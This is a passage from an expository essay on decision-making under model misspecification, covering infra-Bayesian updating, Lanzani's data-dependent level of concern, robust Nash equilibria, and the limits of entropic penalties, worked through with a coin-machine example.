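The switch comes from the constants. The model with θ = 0.3 is worse for a bet on a second head, but it also gave a first tail a high probability. If a first tail would have paid a pound, this model has a constant of 0.7, compared with 0.3 for the other model, and the larger constant makes it less useful as a worst case.

Hanany and Klibanoff point out that updating in Machina's way generally produces preferences of a different type from those the agent started with, which makes the update awkward to repeat. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by allowing constants and unnormalized distributions from the start, so every update produces an object of the same kind.

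An infra-Bayesian agent can also have a prior over several hypotheses and learn which to rely on. The aim is to guarantee that, in the long run, the agent does about as well as the best policy could in the worst case of a true hypothesis, provided early mistakes do no permanent harm. This still requires a true hypothesis, but a hypothesis now counts as true if its set contains the real process, which is much weaker than requiring the hypothesis to be the real process.

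For the machine, the hypothesis "the chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7 at every press, whatever happened before" is true but weak. In the worst case it allows, a one-unit bet on either side loses 0.4 on average, so an agent relying on it would not bet. An agent with larger sets is more likely to have a true hypothesis, but it gets a smaller guarantee.

### Letting the data set the level of concern

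The analyst who refuses the bet on heads at λ = 1 will go on refusing it forever, even if the machine really has a chance of 0.7 and she has seen a million presses. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets the concern respond to how well the models have fitted. The agent has a prior over the models and updates it by Bayes' rule. To value an act, the agent works out its cautious value under each model with an entropic penalty and averages these values using the current weights. A draft of the same paper, Lanzani (2024), gives a formula for the level of concern, 1/λ, after n observations:

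1/λ = L/(cn), where L = log( best fit of any allowed distribution / best fit of the agent's models )

"Fit" means the probability of the data, and c is a positive constant. If the family contains the data-generating process, L usually stays small as n grows, so the concern fades. If the family is false, L/n approaches the divergence of the closest model from the truth. For the fair machine and the family of two, that divergence is about 0.087.

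Lanzani shows that an agent with no concern that her models are wrong can earn less on average than a safe payoff. Suppose the analyst can bet one unit on heads, bet one unit on tails, or take a sure 0.2 at every press of the fair machine. If she follows Bayes' rule and trusts her family of models, she bets whenever the numbers of heads and tails differ by two or more, because she then values the bet on the leading side at 0.28 or higher. After thousands of presses, they nearly always differ by that much. Her bets earn nothing on average, so she earns almost 0.2 less per press than if she took the sure payoff.

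With Lanzani's formula and c = 0.1, her concern settles near 0.87. The favoured bet is then worth about −0.01 to her, so she takes the sure 0.2. With c = 0.5, the bet is worth 0.32 and she keeps betting. She stops betting only if c is below about 0.2.

The cautious value of an act is a minimum over distributions, and the real process is one of them. So the value can't exceed the act's real expected utility plus λ times the divergence of the favoured model from the real process. In the long run, the formula makes that second term equal to c, so the agent never overvalues an act by more than c.

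Lanzani singles out this way of adjusting concern with two requirements. The agent should earn at least the payoff it could guarantee in the worst case, even if its models are wrong, and should have no regrets in the long run if one of them is right. Expected-utility maximization can fail the first requirement, and a fixed level of concern can fail the second, as the analyst's endless refusals illustrate. Agents who judge their models more harshly than the formula prescribes end up following the max-min rule if the models are misspecified, while those who are too lenient end up trusting the closest model completely.

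If the agent's actions affect how well the models fit, behaviour may never settle. In Lanzani's example, a central bank starts with a conservative policy whose results its models explain well, so its concern falls and it tries a more aggressive policy. The models explain the new results badly, so the concern rises and the bank returns to the conservative policy. Lanzani also applies the theory to a study by Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky, in which about 40 per cent of people had beliefs that simplified the tax schedule to a straight line, but 20 per cent fewer acted on such beliefs. People who hold a simple model without fully trusting it might behave like this, though one such finding is weak evidence for the whole theory.

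In Lanzani's account, the agent still uses Bayes' rule to update the weights on the models. Lanzani derives the rule from dynamic consistency, applied only to bets on which process generates the data. But the weights can no longer be probabilities that a model is true. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* adopts Walker's reading of them as probabilities that each model is the best fit. As with the machine, though, updating when every model in the family is false can make those probabilities far too extreme. The agent's concern about misspecification limits the damage, because the agent hardly relies on the favoured model when it chooses.

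### When the evidence comes from other players

A related question arises in games, where players form beliefs about one another from what they observe. Play is in a self-confirming equilibrium if each player does the best she can given her beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. Her beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if she acted differently. In a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, Formenti extends this idea to players who fear that all their conjectures about the others are wrong.

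When players fear that every model is wrong, a Nash equilibrium in which they randomize may no longer be self-confirming. For example, suppose a player can take a sure 0 or bet one unit on an opponent who plays heads and tails equally often. A player without this fear is indifferent, so an equilibrium can have her do each some of the time. If λ is 1, the bet is worth −0.43 to a player with the fear, even though her model of the opponent is right. She therefore always takes the 0 instead of randomizing as the equilibrium requires.

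Formenti defines a stricter notion, the robust Nash equilibrium, in which every action a player uses remains optimal under her cautious evaluation of the correct model. Such equilibria exist if the penalty varies continuously, and they are always self-confirming. Better feedback reduces the set of self-confirming equilibria. Formenti finds that greater caution doesn't always enlarge this set, although it does in earlier models of ambiguity. The earlier results hold if players can observe their payoffs and fear only departures from their models that their feedback can't distinguish from the truth. The second condition seems reasonable for the analyst too, since it is odd to go on fearing that the chance of heads is 0.24 after a million presses with 70 per cent heads.

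### Is caution a good general rule?

It may seem irrational for the analyst to plan for the distribution that would hurt her most, since the machine isn't trying to harm her. Hansen and colleagues reply, in a passage that Lanzani quotes, that the imaginary opponent is a "tool for analyzing the fragility of alternative decision rules". That is a good reason to calculate the cautious value but a weaker reason to choose by it, since a person could note that a bet is fragile and take it anyway. On expected utility alone, she would refuse the one-unit bet only if she thought the chance of heads was below one half, and nothing in the example suggests that she does.

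It is also unclear how cautious to be. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that allowing too many ways for a model to be wrong may leave little of value to say about the decision. As λ approaches zero, the value of each act approaches that of the worst outcome that the models allow for it, however improbable that outcome is. Strzalecki describes how to measure λ by comparing what someone would pay for bets at known and unknown odds, but this shows how cautious she is, not how cautious she should be. Lanzani's formula makes λ depend on the data, but c still has to be chosen, and that choice can be criticised as arbitrary, just like the learning rate of a generalised posterior.

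Ignoring misspecification can have drawbacks, even for someone who is very cautious about ambiguity. Maselli revisits a seller who considers a set of possible distributions for what buyers are willing to pay and chooses the price with the highest guaranteed profit. Ian Ball and Deniz Kattwinkel had found that this guarantee can drop to zero if the set is wrong by an arbitrarily small amount. For example, a seller who is sure that every buyer will pay exactly £10 will set the price at £10, and will sell nothing if the buyers' limit is really £9.99. Maselli shows that if the seller has some concern about misspecification, the profit guarantee of the seller's best price survives small errors in the set.

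The protection is uneven, however. Suppose the analyst posits 0.3 and 0.7, with λ = 1, and is offered a bet on the next hundred presses. She loses 1 unit of utility if between 45 and 55 of them give heads, and gains 0.01 units otherwise. Under both models the probability of a loss is about 0.0011, so the cautious value is still positive, at about 0.008. She accepts, and on the fair machine she loses 73 per cent of the time. This is because the penalty for treating the machine as fair grows by 0.087 with every press and reaches 8.7 after a hundred, far more than the 1 unit she could lose. If she stood to lose 10 units instead, she would refuse the bet however much she could win.

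One remedy is a discounted version of the penalty, which *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* uses for problems without a fixed end. If each press counts 90 per cent as much as the one before, the penalty for treating the machine as fair forever is only 0.87. No choice of λ helps with events that the models rule out. If both models give the machine no chance of jamming, the entropic penalty for any distribution that allows a jam is infinite, and the analyst will bet as if a jam were impossible.
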